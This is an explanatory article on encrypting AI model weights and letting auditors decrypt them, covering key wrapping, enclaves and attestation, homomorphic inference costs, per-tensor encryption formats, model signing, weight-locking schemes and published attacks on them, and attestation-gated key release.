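# Encrypted AI models and the auditors who must decrypt them

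## What does encrypting a model protect, and why does inspection need it decrypted?

A trained AI model is a file of numbers and a description of how to combine them with an input. Anyone with a readable copy can run the model, retrain it to stop refusing requests or post it on the internet, and nobody can take the copy back. Encryption makes the file unreadable without a secret key. A developer can then store the model on other people's computers and leave the key with an authorisation server, which checks each request against a policy and releases the key only to approved parties.

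Regulators, customers and insurers want independent evidence of what an encrypted model can do, and some of that evidence is in the model's weights. To study the weights, an auditor needs them decrypted somewhere, and each decryption creates a readable copy that someone might steal.

### The parties and their secrets

The developer trains the model and wants to keep its weights, and often its design, secret from everyone else, including the companies whose machines run it.

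Those companies, the hosts, are cloud providers or customers with their own data centres. A host wants to assure the other parties that it cannot read their models or data, according to *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design guide from the AI security company Pattern Labs and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. The chip maker NVIDIA presents this as a bargain between developer and customer, in which the model runs on the customer's premises, the customer never sees its weights, and the developer never sees the customer's inputs.

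*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines auditing as rigorous third-party verification of developers' safety and security claims, based on "deep, secure access to non-public information". The developer wants to hide the model's weights from the auditor, but the auditor may also want to hide its inputs from the developer, because a developer that learns the test questions in advance can train its model to pass them. Brundage and colleagues want audit criteria protected against such gaming.

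The operator of the authorisation server holds the keys and must release them only for requests the policy covers. The operator may be the developer, the host or somebody else. The hardware maker builds processors that can seal off part of their memory and sign statements about the software running there. It must keep its signing key secret, because anyone who stole the key could forge the statements the other parties rely on.

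### The building blocks

A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training. Someone who copies them into the same architecture gets the same model, just as copying every slider position onto an identically wired mixing desk gives the same sound. The largest models have between hundreds of billions and a few trillion weights, according to Pattern Labs and Anthropic.

Activations are the intermediate numbers a model computes while processing an input, and they change from one input to the next. Gradients measure how much the result would change if a weight were adjusted slightly. Weights, activations and gradients together make up the model's internals.

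Secret-key encryption uses a single key both to turn plaintext, the readable file, into ciphertext and to turn it back. Modern schemes add an integrity tag, a short value computed with the key. If anyone alters the ciphertext, the tag check fails during decryption. A successful check shows that the file has not changed since the developer encrypted it, but not that it is the same model the developer sells to the public.

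Public-key encryption is like a padlock that anyone can snap shut but only its owner can open. It is slow on large files, so developers normally encrypt the model with a secret data key and use public-key encryption only on that key, a step called key wrapping. A typical data key is 32 bytes long, whereas eight billion weights at two bytes each take up 16 gigabytes. To give another recipient access, the data key's holder wraps the key again for that recipient, without re-encrypting the model.

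An enclave is an area of memory that the processor reserves and the machine's operator cannot read, even with full control of the operating system. The processor also disables debugging tools that could expose the program inside. Large models run on separate accelerator chips, so the protected area has to extend to those chips too.

Remote attestation lets a distant party check what software a machine has loaded before sending it anything valuable. The hardware computes a cryptographic hash of the software (the measurement), signs it and sends it to the other party, who compares it with the expected hash. A match identifies the program but doesn't show that it is harmless. Pattern Labs and Anthropic therefore want all parties to be able to read the enclave's source code. One way they propose to check the finished program is for each party to rebuild it and compare the results.

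### The basic arrangement

In its simplest form, an audit of an encrypted model runs as follows.

1. The developer encrypts the weights under a data key and places that key under the authorisation server's control.
2. The host stores the ciphertext. Ordinary cloud storage will do, since the file is worthless without the key.
3. The auditor fetches the ciphertext and asks the authorisation server for the data key, sending proof of identity and a public key of its own.
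4. The server checks the request against its policy. If the request passes, the server wraps the data key under the auditor's public key and returns it.
5. The auditor unwraps the data key, decrypts the model and inspects it.
6. The server records the request and its decision in a log.
7. When the work is over, the auditor deletes the plaintext and the key.

In Pattern Labs and Anthropic's reference design, an enclave takes the auditor's place in this list. The enclave generates a temporary key pair and includes the public key in its attestation report. The authorisation server verifies the report, encrypts the data key with that public key and sends it back, so only the attested program can decrypt it. In NVIDIA's architecture, the model likewise arrives encrypted, and the program can read the weights inside protected memory only after a key-release service checks the attestation evidence.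 Both designs serve customers who want answers from a model, and an auditor's needs in an enclave differ from theirs. Pattern Labs and Anthropic expressly exclude interpretability research, the study of a model's inner workings, from their scope.

Logging key releases and deleting the decrypted weights protect less than they appear to. A log records who obtained a key and when, but not what happened to the plaintext afterwards, so it would not reveal that somebody copied the weights before the auditor deleted them. Pattern Labs and Anthropic still recommend logging to track down illicit decryption. For particularly risky models, they suggest keeping the key service offline until someone needs the weights, which gives a thief less time to try.

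### At rest, in transit and in use

Security engineers distinguish between data at rest on a disc, data in transit across a network, and data in use, which sits in a processor's working memory while a program computes with it. Encryption protects the first two, since a thief who takes the disc or an eavesdropper on the network gets only ciphertext. Ordinary encryption doesn't protect data in use, because the processor needs the actual value of a weight to multiply it by an input. Running a model takes an enormous number of these multiplications, so the machine that runs it must have the plaintext weights.

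Enclaves protect data in use by restricting access to it through hardware. The weights inside are still plaintext to the running program, and researchers have attacked enclaves with some success. Encryption also protects only the copies that somebody has encrypted. Pattern Labs and Anthropic point to insecure backups and to the readable weights that remain on the developer's machines after training unless the developer destroys them.

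How much plaintext an auditor needs depends on the audit. Under black-box access, the auditor sends inputs and reads outputs. Grey-box access adds some internals, such as selected activations or the probabilities the model assigns to each possible next word. White-box access opens all the internals, including the weights. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) also includes the ability to fine-tune the model (train it further) at the white-box level. The boundaries are not quite settled. Charnock and colleagues say black-box auditors sometimes receive a model's chain of thought (its written intermediate reasoning), while Brundage and colleagues list it under grey-box access.

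Somebody has to decrypt the model at each of these levels, because it cannot answer even a simple question while encrypted. The levels differ in where the decrypted copy is held. For black-box tests, the developer can run the model on the machines that already serve its customers, so the audit creates no new decrypted copy. The simplest form of white-box access puts a decrypted copy on the auditor's machine. As an intermediate option, Charnock and colleagues describe interfaces that let evaluators use some grey-box and white-box tools without direct access to the weights.

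### Why not inspect the ciphertext?

Good encryption hides everything an auditor would need to inspect in a model. Suppose a developer encrypts two models of the same size, one harmless and one with a hidden instruction to sabotage code on a certain date. Without the key, an auditor sees two files that look like random bytes and can't tell which is which with better than even odds, unless the encryption is broken.

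Homomorphic encryption lets a server compute on data without decrypting it. CKKS, the most common scheme in this work, packs thousands of numbers into one ciphertext and lets the server add, multiply and rotate them. The result is also encrypted, and only the key holder can read it. Language models are poorly suited to CKKS because they rely on functions such as exponentials and square roots, which programmers must replace with long approximations built from additions and multiplications. A ciphertext also supports only a limited number of successive multiplications before the server must refresh it through a computationally intensive procedure called bootstrapping.

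*Cerium* (Jayashankar, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reports how much time and storage encryption adds when running Llama-3-8B, a small, openly available language model with eight billion weights. With a prompt of 128 tokens (words or pieces of words), an NVIDIA B200 chip produced the first token of the answer in 0.02 seconds without encryption and in 241 seconds with it, roughly 12,000 times as long. The encrypted run needed 5,890 bootstraps. Using eight chips cut the encrypted time to 43 seconds. In the form the encrypted calculation requires, the weights took up 112 terabytes, which the team compressed to 982 gigabytes.

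The technique is improving quickly. *TurboFHE* (You, Yang and colleagues, 2026) processed a prompt of the same length in 94.5 seconds on a single H100, an older NVIDIA chip on which Jayashankar and colleagues had needed 370 seconds. On eight H100s, it took 25.3 seconds. Writing the answer takes longer because the model produces it one token at a time. *Cachemir* (2026) reports 1.61 minutes per token for Llama-3-8B. At that rate, a 500-token reply would take more than thirteen hours.

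Jayashankar and colleagues argue that delays of tens of seconds are acceptable for offline analysis and batch work, and an audit is offline work. Judging by prompt-processing times alone, such delays would be acceptable when auditing a small model. In about three days, an auditor could run 10,000 short prompts through the eight-chip machine described by You and colleagues.

But these experiments encrypt the user's question and leave the weights in plaintext on the server, whereas an audit of an encrypted model would need the weights encrypted. *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation for Privacy-Preserving Llama 3 8B Inference* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which reports a time of 366.4 seconds on one H100, states that it does not protect the model's weights. *Efficient Decoding Methods for Language Models on Encrypted Data* (2025) lists encrypted weights and encrypted queries as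 the two common choices. Encrypting the weights is harder. When only the question is encrypted, the server mostly multiplies plaintext weights by encrypted activations. When the weights are encrypted, the first layer's output is already ciphertext, so from the second layer onwards the server must multiply ciphertext by ciphertext. *General Linear-Layer Algorithms for Privacy-Preserving Transformer Inference* (2026) reports that this takes substantially more computation. The published times are therefore best read as a lower bound for an audit of encrypted weights, and they are for a model far smaller than the ones that worry regulators most.

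Some systems keep a model encrypted while it runs. *HE-OFT* (2026) describes one called slytHErin, which evaluates a neural network encrypted under a key that several parties share. *HE-OFT* itself uses encrypted computation only in a small unit that comes after the main part of the model. Neither is a white-box audit of a large language model.

Faster chips would not solve the last problem, which is that a white-box auditor needs to read the activations, and activations give away weights. Homomorphic computation leaves the activations encrypted, so the key holder would have to decrypt them for the auditor. In *Feasibility of Homomorphic Inference for a Genomic Foundation Model*, Galanopoulos, Provatas and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026) encountered this problem with a design in which the user decrypts intermediate values at fixed points. Processing a single input took 6,683 seconds on a model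 of only 0.1 billion weights. They also concede that a determined user could recover the weights with little effort, because the visible activations divide the network into short segments that can be solved separately.

### The conflict

As long as only the developer can decrypt the model, outsiders depend on the developer's account of its internals. But if an auditor is given access to the decrypted weights, the weights could also leak through the auditor's machine, staff or passwords.

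The risk of a leak grows with the number of places that hold the plaintext. If each of *n* places has an independent chance *p* of leaking it in a given year, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With a made-up *p* of 1%, that chance is 1% for one place and about 9.6% for ten. In practice, leaks aren't independent and some places are less secure than others, so the weakest may account for most of the risk. Withdrawing an auditor's key afterwards doesn't protect a copy that has already leaked.

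Refusing auditors access also carries risk. Charnock and colleagues expect shallow access to produce more false negatives, in which an evaluation misses a dangerous capability. They consider leaks by evaluators unlikely and think that safeguards used in other industries, such as audit trails, expiring accounts and on-site review rooms, can probably contain the risk. That judgement is about auditors in general. If a model could help an attacker cause mass harm, the public would suffer from a danger that nobody found and also from the theft of the weights.

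## How is a model encrypted, stored and shipped?

A developer can encrypt a model file as one block or encrypt each tensor separately. A tensor is an array of numbers, such as a layer's weight matrix, and a large language model has several hundred. The choice affects how much of the file an auditor must decrypt to examine one layer, and how much someone without a key can learn from the file.

### Whole files and separate tensors

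Encrypting the whole file is simpler. *Encrypt a model*, a page in the Unity game engine's documentation, gives a short program that writes a random starting value, encrypts the entire model with AES (a standard secret-key cipher) and saves the result. To load the model, the application decrypts it with the key. Someone without the key learns little beyond the file's size. But the application can't find a particular layer until it has decrypted the model's description, and Unity's program decrypts everything. The program also writes no integrity tag, so tampering can go unnoticed.

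*CryptoTensors* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2025) encrypts each tensor separately. Its format extends Safetensors, which Hugging Face, a company that hosts models for download, introduced to replace Python's pickle files. Opening a pickle file can run any code its author put there, whereas a Safetensors file holds only data. It has a short prefix, then a header that lists each tensor's name, shape, number format and byte position, and then a body with the numbers themselves. A program can use the header to load one tensor and leave the rest on the disc, which engineers call lazy loading.

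Lazy loading needs a readable header, so Zhu and colleagues encrypt only the body. They put the integrity tags in the header instead of next to the data, so an encrypted tensor takes up exactly as many bytes as a plain one and every byte position stays correct. An ordinary Safetensors program can still open the file, but the numbers it reads will be meaningless.

CryptoTensors adds four fields to the header. One gives the location of the keys, which may be a local file, a web address or an authorisation server. Another holds the encryption details of each tensor, including its data key, which the developer has encrypted with a master key. The other two hold the access policy and a digital signature over the header.

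When a recipient opens the file, the loading program checks the signature, evaluates the part of the policy meant for the local machine and requests the master key. If an authorisation server holds that key, the server checks the signature again and applies its own part of the policy. The local check offers little protection against a recipient who can edit the loading program. Once the program has the master key, it decrypts each tensor on first use and keeps the plaintext in memory.

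Almost all of the measured slowdown from encryption occurs when saving and loading the model. Zhu and colleagues tested six Qwen3 language models with 0.6 to 32 billion weights. In vLLM, a widely used program for running language models, encrypted models took 6 to 20 times as long to load as plain ones. The largest model took 112 seconds to load instead of 7.6. Once loaded, it generated text at nearly the same speed as the plain version, 42.9 tokens per second compared with 43.1.

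Decryption accounts for only a small part of the delay. Loading one tensor of about 300 megabytes took 0.41 seconds, of which decryption took 0.055 seconds and copying and converting the data took most of the rest. A better program could probably remove much of that overhead, but two minutes of loading hardly matters in an audit that lasts days or weeks.

### A worked example with 70 billion weights

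A model with 70 billion weights at two bytes each takes up 140 gigabytes. Suppose it has 700 tensors, close to the 707 in the largest model that Zhu and colleagues tested. The average tensor is then 200 megabytes.

The developer draws a random 32-byte data key for each tensor and encrypts the tensor with AES-GCM, a version of AES that also produces an integrity tag. Each encryption also needs a fresh starting value, or initialisation vector. The developer then wraps every data key under the master key, and the wrapping produces a starting value and a tag of its own. With the usual AES-GCM sizes, the file contains:

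| Item | Per tensor | For 700 tensors |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypted weights | 200 MB on average | 140 GB |
| Starting value and tag for the weights | 12 + 16 bytes | 19.6 KB |
| Wrapped data key | 32 bytes | 22.4 KB |
| Starting value and tag for the wrapped key | 12 + 16 bytes | 19.6 KB |

The header stores these values as text with labels, which makes them longer. Zhu and colleagues measured about 0.25 kilobytes of extra header per tensor, or roughly 175 kilobytes for this model, which is about a millionth of the file.

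If someone flips a single bit in one tensor, that tensor's tag check fails, and the program can still load the other 699. An auditor who wants to study one weight matrix can decrypt about 200 megabytes and leave the rest encrypted.

To give a second auditor access, the authorisation server wraps the 32-byte master key under that auditor's public key, which produces a message of a few hundred bytes at most. If the developer prefers to give each auditor a different master key, it must wrap the 700 data keys again. The new wrapped keys, with their starting values and tags, total 42 kilobytes. In both cases the 140 gigabytes of ciphertext do not change, so both auditors can download the same file.

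Re-encrypting the model would not take much computing time. AES would encrypt 140 gigabytes in about 20 seconds at the speed Zhu and colleagues measured for the encryption step alone. But somebody would have to decrypt the whole model first, creating another opportunity for theft, and then store and send a second file. The transfer alone would take about 19 minutes at one gigabit per second.

The drawback of sharing one ciphertext is that an auditor who kept the master key can still open any copy of that file after the audit ends. New data keys protect only copies encrypted later.

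Separate data keys could also let a developer show an auditor some layers and withhold others. The published design of CryptoTensors doesn't allow this, because the server sends a master key that opens every encrypted tensor. To release a single layer, the server would have to keep the master key, unwrap that layer's data keys itself and send only those keys.

### What the readable header shows

Anyone who downloads a CryptoTensors file can read the names and shapes of its tensors without a key. One tensor in the benchmark by Zhu and colleagues has 151,936 rows and 1,024 columns. If its name identifies it as the table that assigns a list of numbers to each token, a reader can tell that the model has a vocabulary of up to 151,936 tokens and represents each with 1,024 numbers. The reader can also work out the number of layers from the repeated names and the total number of weights from the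 shapes.

An unencrypted header reveals little of value about a fine-tuned public model, although it may well show which public model the company started from. If a developer's design is unpublished, the header gives away part of a trade secret. Giving the tensors meaningless names would hide some of this information, but their shapes would still be visible. The header is also useful to an auditor, who can check a developer's claim about its model's size before asking for any key.

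CryptoTensors also lets the developer encrypt only some of the tensors. Encrypting a tenth of them added about 5% to the time it took to save an eight-billion-weight model. Zhu and colleagues suggest encrypting only the proprietary or fine-tuned parts. They measured how much this reduced time and memory use, but not how much of the model's ability an attacker could rebuild from the unencrypted tensors. Their claim of strong confidentiality for partly encrypted files therefore lacks evidence.

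### Does the auditor have the deployed model?

Anyone who holds the data key can produce a valid integrity tag for different weights. A digital signature identifies the file's maker, because only the holder of a private key can produce it. Anyone can check it with the matching public key. In CryptoTensors, the signature covers the header, which contains the tags, so it also protects the body. The signature also detects a swap that the tags alone could miss, in which someone exchanges two layers of equal size along with their keys and tags.

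The loading program finds the public key by following a reference in the header it is about to check. This is a weakness because an impostor could write a new header, sign it and refer to their own public key. The auditor should therefore get the developer's public key, or a certificate for it, by some other route.

A model usually comes with other files, such as its configuration and its tokeniser, which splits text into tokens. CoSAI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a paper from an industry coalition on AI security, recommends signing one list of hashes that covers all these files. The recipient checks the signature, recomputes each hash from the files on disc and accepts the model only if they all match. The signature is stored in a separate file and works with any model format. NVIDIA has signed every model it publishes in its NGC catalogue this way since March 2025.

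CoSAI wants developers to sign models as early as possible, since an insider could alter a model between the end of training and its publication. Signing before encryption also helps auditors, because random data keys and starting values give two encrypted copies of the same model different hashes. If the developer signs the hashes of the plaintext weights, an auditor can recompute them after decryption and compare them across copies.

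Even a perfect match doesn't show that customers get the model the auditor checked, because a developer could sign a well-behaved model, send it to the auditor and serve customers a different one. To rule this out, the auditor needs the hash of the weights that the production machines load. It must come from a source the developer cannot falsify, such as an attestation report that includes the hash.

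A hash mismatch can also have a routine cause, since many developers compress a model's weights before serving it and the compressed file has a new hash. CoSAI describes chains of signatures that record how one version of a model came from another. An auditor could follow such a chain from the production file back to the original, as long as it trusts whoever signed each step. Auditing the compressed version would be safer, since that is the one the public uses.

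### What a repository can no longer check

Encryption interferes with inspection before any auditor is involved. A model repository can scan a plaintext pickle file for instructions that would run harmful code. If the uploader has encrypted the whole file, the scanner can read only random-looking bytes. Nobody can then check for the code until the file is decrypted on the user's machine, when the user may be about to run it.

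Encrypting only the tensors of a Safetensors file largely avoids this problem, because tensors are numbers that the loading program never runs as code. The repository can still read the header and scan any unencrypted programs that come with the model. But it can't examine the weights, so it can't tell whether an upload is a copy of somebody else's model, or closely resembles a model in which researchers have already found a backdoor (hidden behaviour that a particular input triggers).

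A signed hash of the plaintext weights lets an auditor check only whether an encrypted model is identical to a known one. Changing a single weight changes the hash completely, so anyone can disguise a copy in seconds.

The repository could ask for the decryption key, but the model could then leak from there too. CoSAI's framework also allows an outside party to sign a statement about a model with a given hash. A scanning company could examine the unencrypted weights and sign its result, and the repository would check only the signature. Users would then depend on the scanner's competence and honesty, and on the developer having encrypted the same weights that the scanner saw.

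### Models extracted from phone apps

Phone apps gave researchers an early example of developers shipping encrypted models to devices they don't control. Many apps contain small models, for example to recognise faces or read text from a photograph. To use its model, the app must decrypt it on a phone that belongs to the user.

In *Mind Your Weight(s)* (2020), Zhichuang Sun and colleagues describe ModelXtractor, a tool they built to test this protection. In their deliberately simple attack, the attacker installs the app on their own phone, runs it and uses off-the-shelf analysis tools to find the model in memory and export it. ModelXtractor mainly targets models that developers encrypt for transport and storage but leave unprotected in use. The app decrypts the model, so the attacker doesn't need to break the cipher or find the key.

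Designers who now want to put language models on phones are concerned about the same weakness. *TZ-LLM* (2025), which proposes running such models inside the protected area of Arm processors, cites an earlier study that found most apps left their models completely unprotected. The others encrypted the files, but attackers could still extract the weights from memory. *TZ-LLM* does not add a new survey of apps, so it isn't evidence that the proportion is the same today.

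An auditor who decrypts a model on its own computer has the same technical access to the model as a phone's owner has to a model inside an app. Unlike an anonymous app user, though, the auditor has signed a contract and has a reputation to lose.

### Weights that need a credential

Some researchers have tried to protect the model while it runs by changing its weights. The developer ships a file that a program can execute directly, but that gives good answers only to someone with a credential. The check for the credential has to be part of the model's calculation. *OML* (Cheng, Contente and colleagues, 2024) considers a program that instead checks a signed permission and runs the model only if the permission is valid. A user who can read that program can find the check, delete it and have the original model.

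*A Model Obfuscation and Controllable Authorization Scheme for Deep Learning* (Song, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes KeyObf, a scheme that multiplies a layer's weights by a secret factor α and corrects the result later in the network by multiplying it by 1/α. KeyObf splits the correction into two factors, one stored in the shipped model and the other in the user's credential. If α is 0.2, the correction is 5, and KeyObf might put 0.25 in the model and 20 in the credential. Without the 20, the signal has the wrong size from that point on and the model's answers become useless.

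The credential contains all the missing numbers, encrypted under a key for that user. To add another user, the developer encrypts the same numbers under that user's key without changing the model, much as in key wrapping. In tests on six small image-recognition models, authorised users got almost the same accuracy as before, but the average running time rose from 209 to 391 milliseconds.

The protection was incomplete. Song and colleagues extracted 48.9% of the weights by running an analysis tool on the working models. They also used an automated search to try to recover the missing numbers, testing each guess on 100 labelled images. With ten numbers missing, the search restored at least 90% of the original accuracy in all three trials. With 44 missing, it never reached that threshold, but the models still averaged 52.6% accuracy, compared with roughly 72% for the original. With 88 or more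 missing, the search failed.

Song and colleagues stopped each search after 2,000 attempts, but an attacker with the file on a private machine can make far more. The scheme also does not protect against a dishonest customer, because every user's credential unlocks the same numbers. If one user extracts and publishes them, anyone can run the model.

Cheng and colleagues describe an ideal lock, in which the user sends the owner a short code computed from each input and receives a permission valid only for that input. The shipped model's answer must be almost the same as the original's with the permission and clearly worse without it. They prove that no such scheme can be perfectly secure against an attacker with unlimited computing power and unlimited permitted queries, because the attacker could learn to imitate the answers. The owner must therefore limit the number of permissions. They also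 prove that indistinguishability obfuscation, a very strong form of program scrambling, would be enough to build a lock that is secure against attackers with realistic computing power. They say the obfuscation that developers can use today has no provable guarantee.

OML 1.0, the version that was built, is designed to detect unauthorised use of a model rather than prevent it. The owner trains the model to give secret responses to secret questions, and later sends those questions to publicly available AI services. If a service gives the secret response but has no record of permission for that query, its operator loses a deposit. An operator that skips authorisation for a fraction *a* of its queries escapes *n* checks with probability (1 − *a*)ⁿ. If it skips 10% and faces 50 checks, its chance of escaping is about 0.5%. This may deter a business with a deposit at stake, but the owner can't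 send the questions to a copy that a thief runs in private.

*Taylor Unswift* (Wang, Chuang and colleagues, 2024) proposes TaylorMLP, a method for releasing language models that requires no credential. Anyone can run the released model, but the paper reports that generation takes four to eight times as long, and a user who wants full speed has to ask the developer for the original weights. The paper describes reconstructing those weights from the released numbers as infeasible.

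The method rewrites part of each layer as a Taylor series, a sum that approximates a curve from its derivatives at one point. Take a weight *W* that multiplies the output of a known function *f*. Instead of *W*, the developer publishes a series of products:

Θₙ = *W* · *f*⁽ⁿ⁾(*u*) / *n*!

Here *f*⁽ⁿ⁾ is the *n*th derivative of *f*, and *u* is a point that the developer keeps secret. A user can calculate the layer's output from the products without knowing *W* or *u*.

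Yang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Provable (In)Secure Model Weight Release Schemes*, broke this scheme with basic algebra. Every product contains the same *W*, so dividing one by another cancels it and leaves an equation whose only unknown is *u*. Suppose that *W* is 3 and that the first and second derivatives at the secret point are 0.8 and 0.4. The developer publishes Θ₁ = 2.4 and Θ₂ = 0.6. The attacker doubles Θ₂ to undo the division by 2!, then divides 2.4 by the result, 1.2, to get 2. Since *f* is public, the attacker can search numerically for the point where its first derivative is twice its second. The first derivative there is 0.8, and dividing 2.4 by 0.8 recovers the weight, 3.

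On six models with up to 13 billion weights, the attack recovered between 99.76% and 100% of the weights that TaylorMLP had transformed, each to within 1% of its true value. Attacking the largest model took less than ten minutes on an ordinary processor and cost an estimated $0.22. Wang and colleagues had tested whether users could rebuild the weights by training on data, which is much harder than this attack.

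Yang and colleagues also propose formal tests for such schemes. A scheme passes the easiest test if an attacker who sees the released file can't recover the original weights. It passes a stricter test if the attacker can't tell which of two known sets of weights the file came from. Good encryption passes the stricter test as long as the attacker lacks the key. A model that anyone can run will usually fail it, because an attacker can compare the model's outputs with those of the two candidates.

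An attacker who knows exactly how AES works still can't decrypt a file without the key, and decades of failed public attempts to break the cipher support that claim. A weight lock has to leave enough information in the file for the model to run, and it is safe only as long as nobody finds a shortcut through the calculation. If somebody does, the developer can't fix the copies it has already released.

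A lock like KeyObf is also a poor fit for white-box audits, because the credential makes the model run correctly but doesn't restore the original file. KeyObf replaces the names of the model's operations with random strings, records false layer sizes and adds dummy connections. These changes are meant to hinder thieves who study the model's structure, but they would equally hinder an auditor with a valid credential. With ordinary encryption, an auditor who receives the key gets the model exactly as the developer built it.

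## How does the authorisation server decide whether to release a key?

An authorisation server can check who is asking for a key, what software will receive it, or both. Checking identity is simpler and works with any computer. Checking the software requires an enclave, but it gives the developer some control over what happens to the model after decryption.

### Release by identity

*Distributed Architecture for Artificial Intelligence Model Distribution and Access Control*, a patent filing, describes a licensing server for AI models. The developer gives this server the decryption key and the licence terms. If a request from a customer's device meets the terms, the server returns a package containing the licence and the key. The developer sends the encrypted model to a separate central server, which copies it to distribution servers in different cities. The device downloads the file from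 whichever distribution server responds fastest.

The terms can limit who uses the model, on which devices, in what way and for how long. A developer might list approved accounts and hardware identifiers, set an expiry date or cap the number of uses. The filing also allows separate keys and licences for a model's structure and its weights, so a developer could show an auditor the structure while withholding the weights.

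3GPP's *TS 33.501*, the security specification for 5G mobile networks, describes an identity check for when one vendor's equipment needs a machine-learning model from another's. Each component registers with a central function called the NRF, and a component that supplies models also registers a list of the vendors allowed to retrieve them. When another component requests access, the NRF checks whether the requester's vendor is on that list. If it is, the NRF issues an access token, which the requester presents to the supplier as proof of permission. The diagrams in 3GPP's *Security aspects of enablers for Network Automation for 5G* (2023), a draft amendment to the specification, label the NRF "Authorization Server".

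The NRF, however, releases tokens, not decryption keys. 3GPP requires encrypted storage unless the supplier and the storage platform belong to the same system, vendor and security domain. It leaves the encryption method to the vendors and does not specify how they distribute keys. In the edition that the European standards body ETSI published in October 2024, the recipient decrypts the model by whatever method the vendor has implemented. The standard therefore controls who may fetch the file but leaves vendors to arrange privately who can read it. The supplier also relies on the NRF to verify the requester's vendor because it cannot do so itself.

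An identity check doesn't show what the recipient's machine will do with the plaintext. Suppose an auditor with a valid contract requests a key while using a computer infected with malware. The server correctly recognises the auditor and releases the key, and the malware copies the weights. A thief with the auditor's password would also get the key. Licence terms have a similar weakness, because an expiry date is checked on the recipient's machine, and anyone who controls that machine can bypass the check.

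The licensing server in the patent filing can also check data about the device against the licence's security requirements, such as protected memory. But the device reports this data itself, and altered software could send false data unless the hardware signs it. Even accurate data doesn't describe the program that will read the model.

Identities can also be wrong inside a data centre. *Attestation-gated Key Release for Confidential Computing Workloads*, a blog post from Confidential AI, which sells such a system, describes how this can happen in Kubernetes, software that runs programs across many machines. Normally, a program presents an identity issued by Kubernetes' control plane, and a secrets server returns the secrets that identity is entitled to. Whoever operates the control plane could give an approved identity to a different program. If the operator is an outside host, the developer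 would be relying on the party that encryption was meant to keep away from the weights.

### Release by attestation

In NVIDIA's reference architecture, the release of a key depends on evidence from the machine. The developer builds and signs a program image, encrypts the model and writes a release policy, then places the keys and the policy in a key management system. The host starts the image in a confidential virtual machine, an enclave that holds a whole operating system. The steps that come next, listed below, are from the virtual-machine version of NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow*. It explains little about the purpose of most of them, but it is fairly easy to see what would go wrong without them.

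1. A service called the verifier sends the enclave a nonce, a random number for one use only, and the enclave must include it in its evidence. Otherwise, a host could record a good attestation report and send it again after changing the software.
2. The enclave collects signed evidence from the processor, including measurements of the software it has loaded. This prevents someone from obtaining the key on an ordinary machine, where the host can read the memory.
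3. The enclave collects evidence from the GPU too. Without it, a host could pair a protected processor with an unprotected GPU and read the weights when the program copies them across.
4. The verifier compares all the evidence with reference values, which are the measurements and settings that the parties have approved. A genuine signature shows that real hardware produced the report, but that hardware may be running a modified program or old firmware. The verifier rejects both, along with disabled security features and revoked certificates.
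5. The key broker, the part of the authorisation server that handles keys, checks the requester's identity and the verifier's result. This stops an outsider from running an exact copy of the approved program to open a model they have no right to use.
6. The broker sends the key into the enclave over a secure channel, so the host can't read it on the way.
7. The program reads the model inside protected memory and only then starts accepting requests. The host's discs never need to hold the plaintext.

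The authorisation server still checks who is requesting the key, but it now also checks the machine they are using, and it releases the key only if both are approved.

These checks are reliable only if the list of reference values is correct. NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow* describes a Kubernetes version in which the host and the supplier of the enclave software register these values. If the host could add entries alone, it could register the measurement of a modified program, which would then pass the comparison. The developer therefore needs to approve the list or at least see every change. NVIDIA's *Appendix C. Component Responsibilities and Interfaces* calls for a defined registration process and for logs that record the policy version and the identifier of the reference value. With those logs, an investigator could find out which list was in force when the broker released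 a key.

The measurements also have to cover the right software. Confidential AI points out that an attestation report usually covers what the virtual machine loaded when it started, so on its system two programs on the same machine had identical attestations even though they ran different code. If the broker had relied on those reports alone, either program could have fetched the other's secrets, so the company had to add a way to identify each program separately. NVIDIA starts each Kubernetes workload inside a measured virtual machine and includes the workload and its runtime policy in the evidence.

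The decision also depends on launch arguments, the options someone sets when starting a program. In Confidential AI's design, an approved program started with different arguments receives the encrypted model but no key. This check would be important for an audit tool because a single argument might determine whether the tool saves activations inside the enclave or sends them elsewhere.

### The Weight Custody Manifest

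In September 2026, OPAQUE, a company that runs AI workloads in enclaves, released the Weight Custody Manifest, an open specification that gives the developer a formal say over the reference values. OPAQUE's chief platform officer, Imran Siddique, explains the design in the Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure*.

A manifest is a document that identifies one set of weights and states the conditions for unlocking them. It lists the measurements of the approved programs and the hardware evidence that the broker must require. The developer and the custodian, which operates the key-release service, both sign the policy. A separate, optional link connects the manifest to a signature showing where the model came from.

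The broker also needs an advance record of which manifest the parties agreed on. Otherwise, an impostor could write looser conditions and sign them with their own keys, as with the headers of CryptoTensors files. In the public example, the broker stores the identity of the agreed manifest beforehand and does not rely on a policy supplied by the requester.

To bind a key to one launch, the broker issues a single-use challenge, equivalent to NVIDIA's nonce. The enclave returns the challenge with a temporary public key, which the broker uses to encrypt the data key, as in Pattern Labs and Anthropic's design. An attacker who forwards evidence from someone else's approved enclave can't decrypt the reply, because only that enclave has the private key.

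The enclave must renew its permission at intervals set by the policy. If it misses a renewal, it must stop serving the model and wipe the key. Siddique says deployment teams still have to connect these rules to the program that runs the model and find a suitable source of time. A host that controls the enclave's clock could slow the clock to extend the permission. He also cautions that a change of status in a Python program doesn't prove that the key is gone from memory. The decrypted weights need wiping too, because they can be used without the key.

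The specification comes with 91 test cases. According to Help Net Security's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware*, they fall into four levels of 32, 37, 12 and 10 cases. The Agentic AI Foundation article says they cover manifest signatures, key release, custody while the model runs, and the lineage of derived models. The reference software passed every case in OPAQUE's own test, which was not an independent certification.

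The cases test whether the software makes the right decision for a given piece of evidence. They use synthetic certificates instead of ones from processor makers, and they do not cryptographically verify GPU evidence. A perfect score therefore does not show whether a particular server protects the weights. The public demonstration is even further from a real deployment, since it runs the broker and the workload in one ordinary Python process with a placeholder key.

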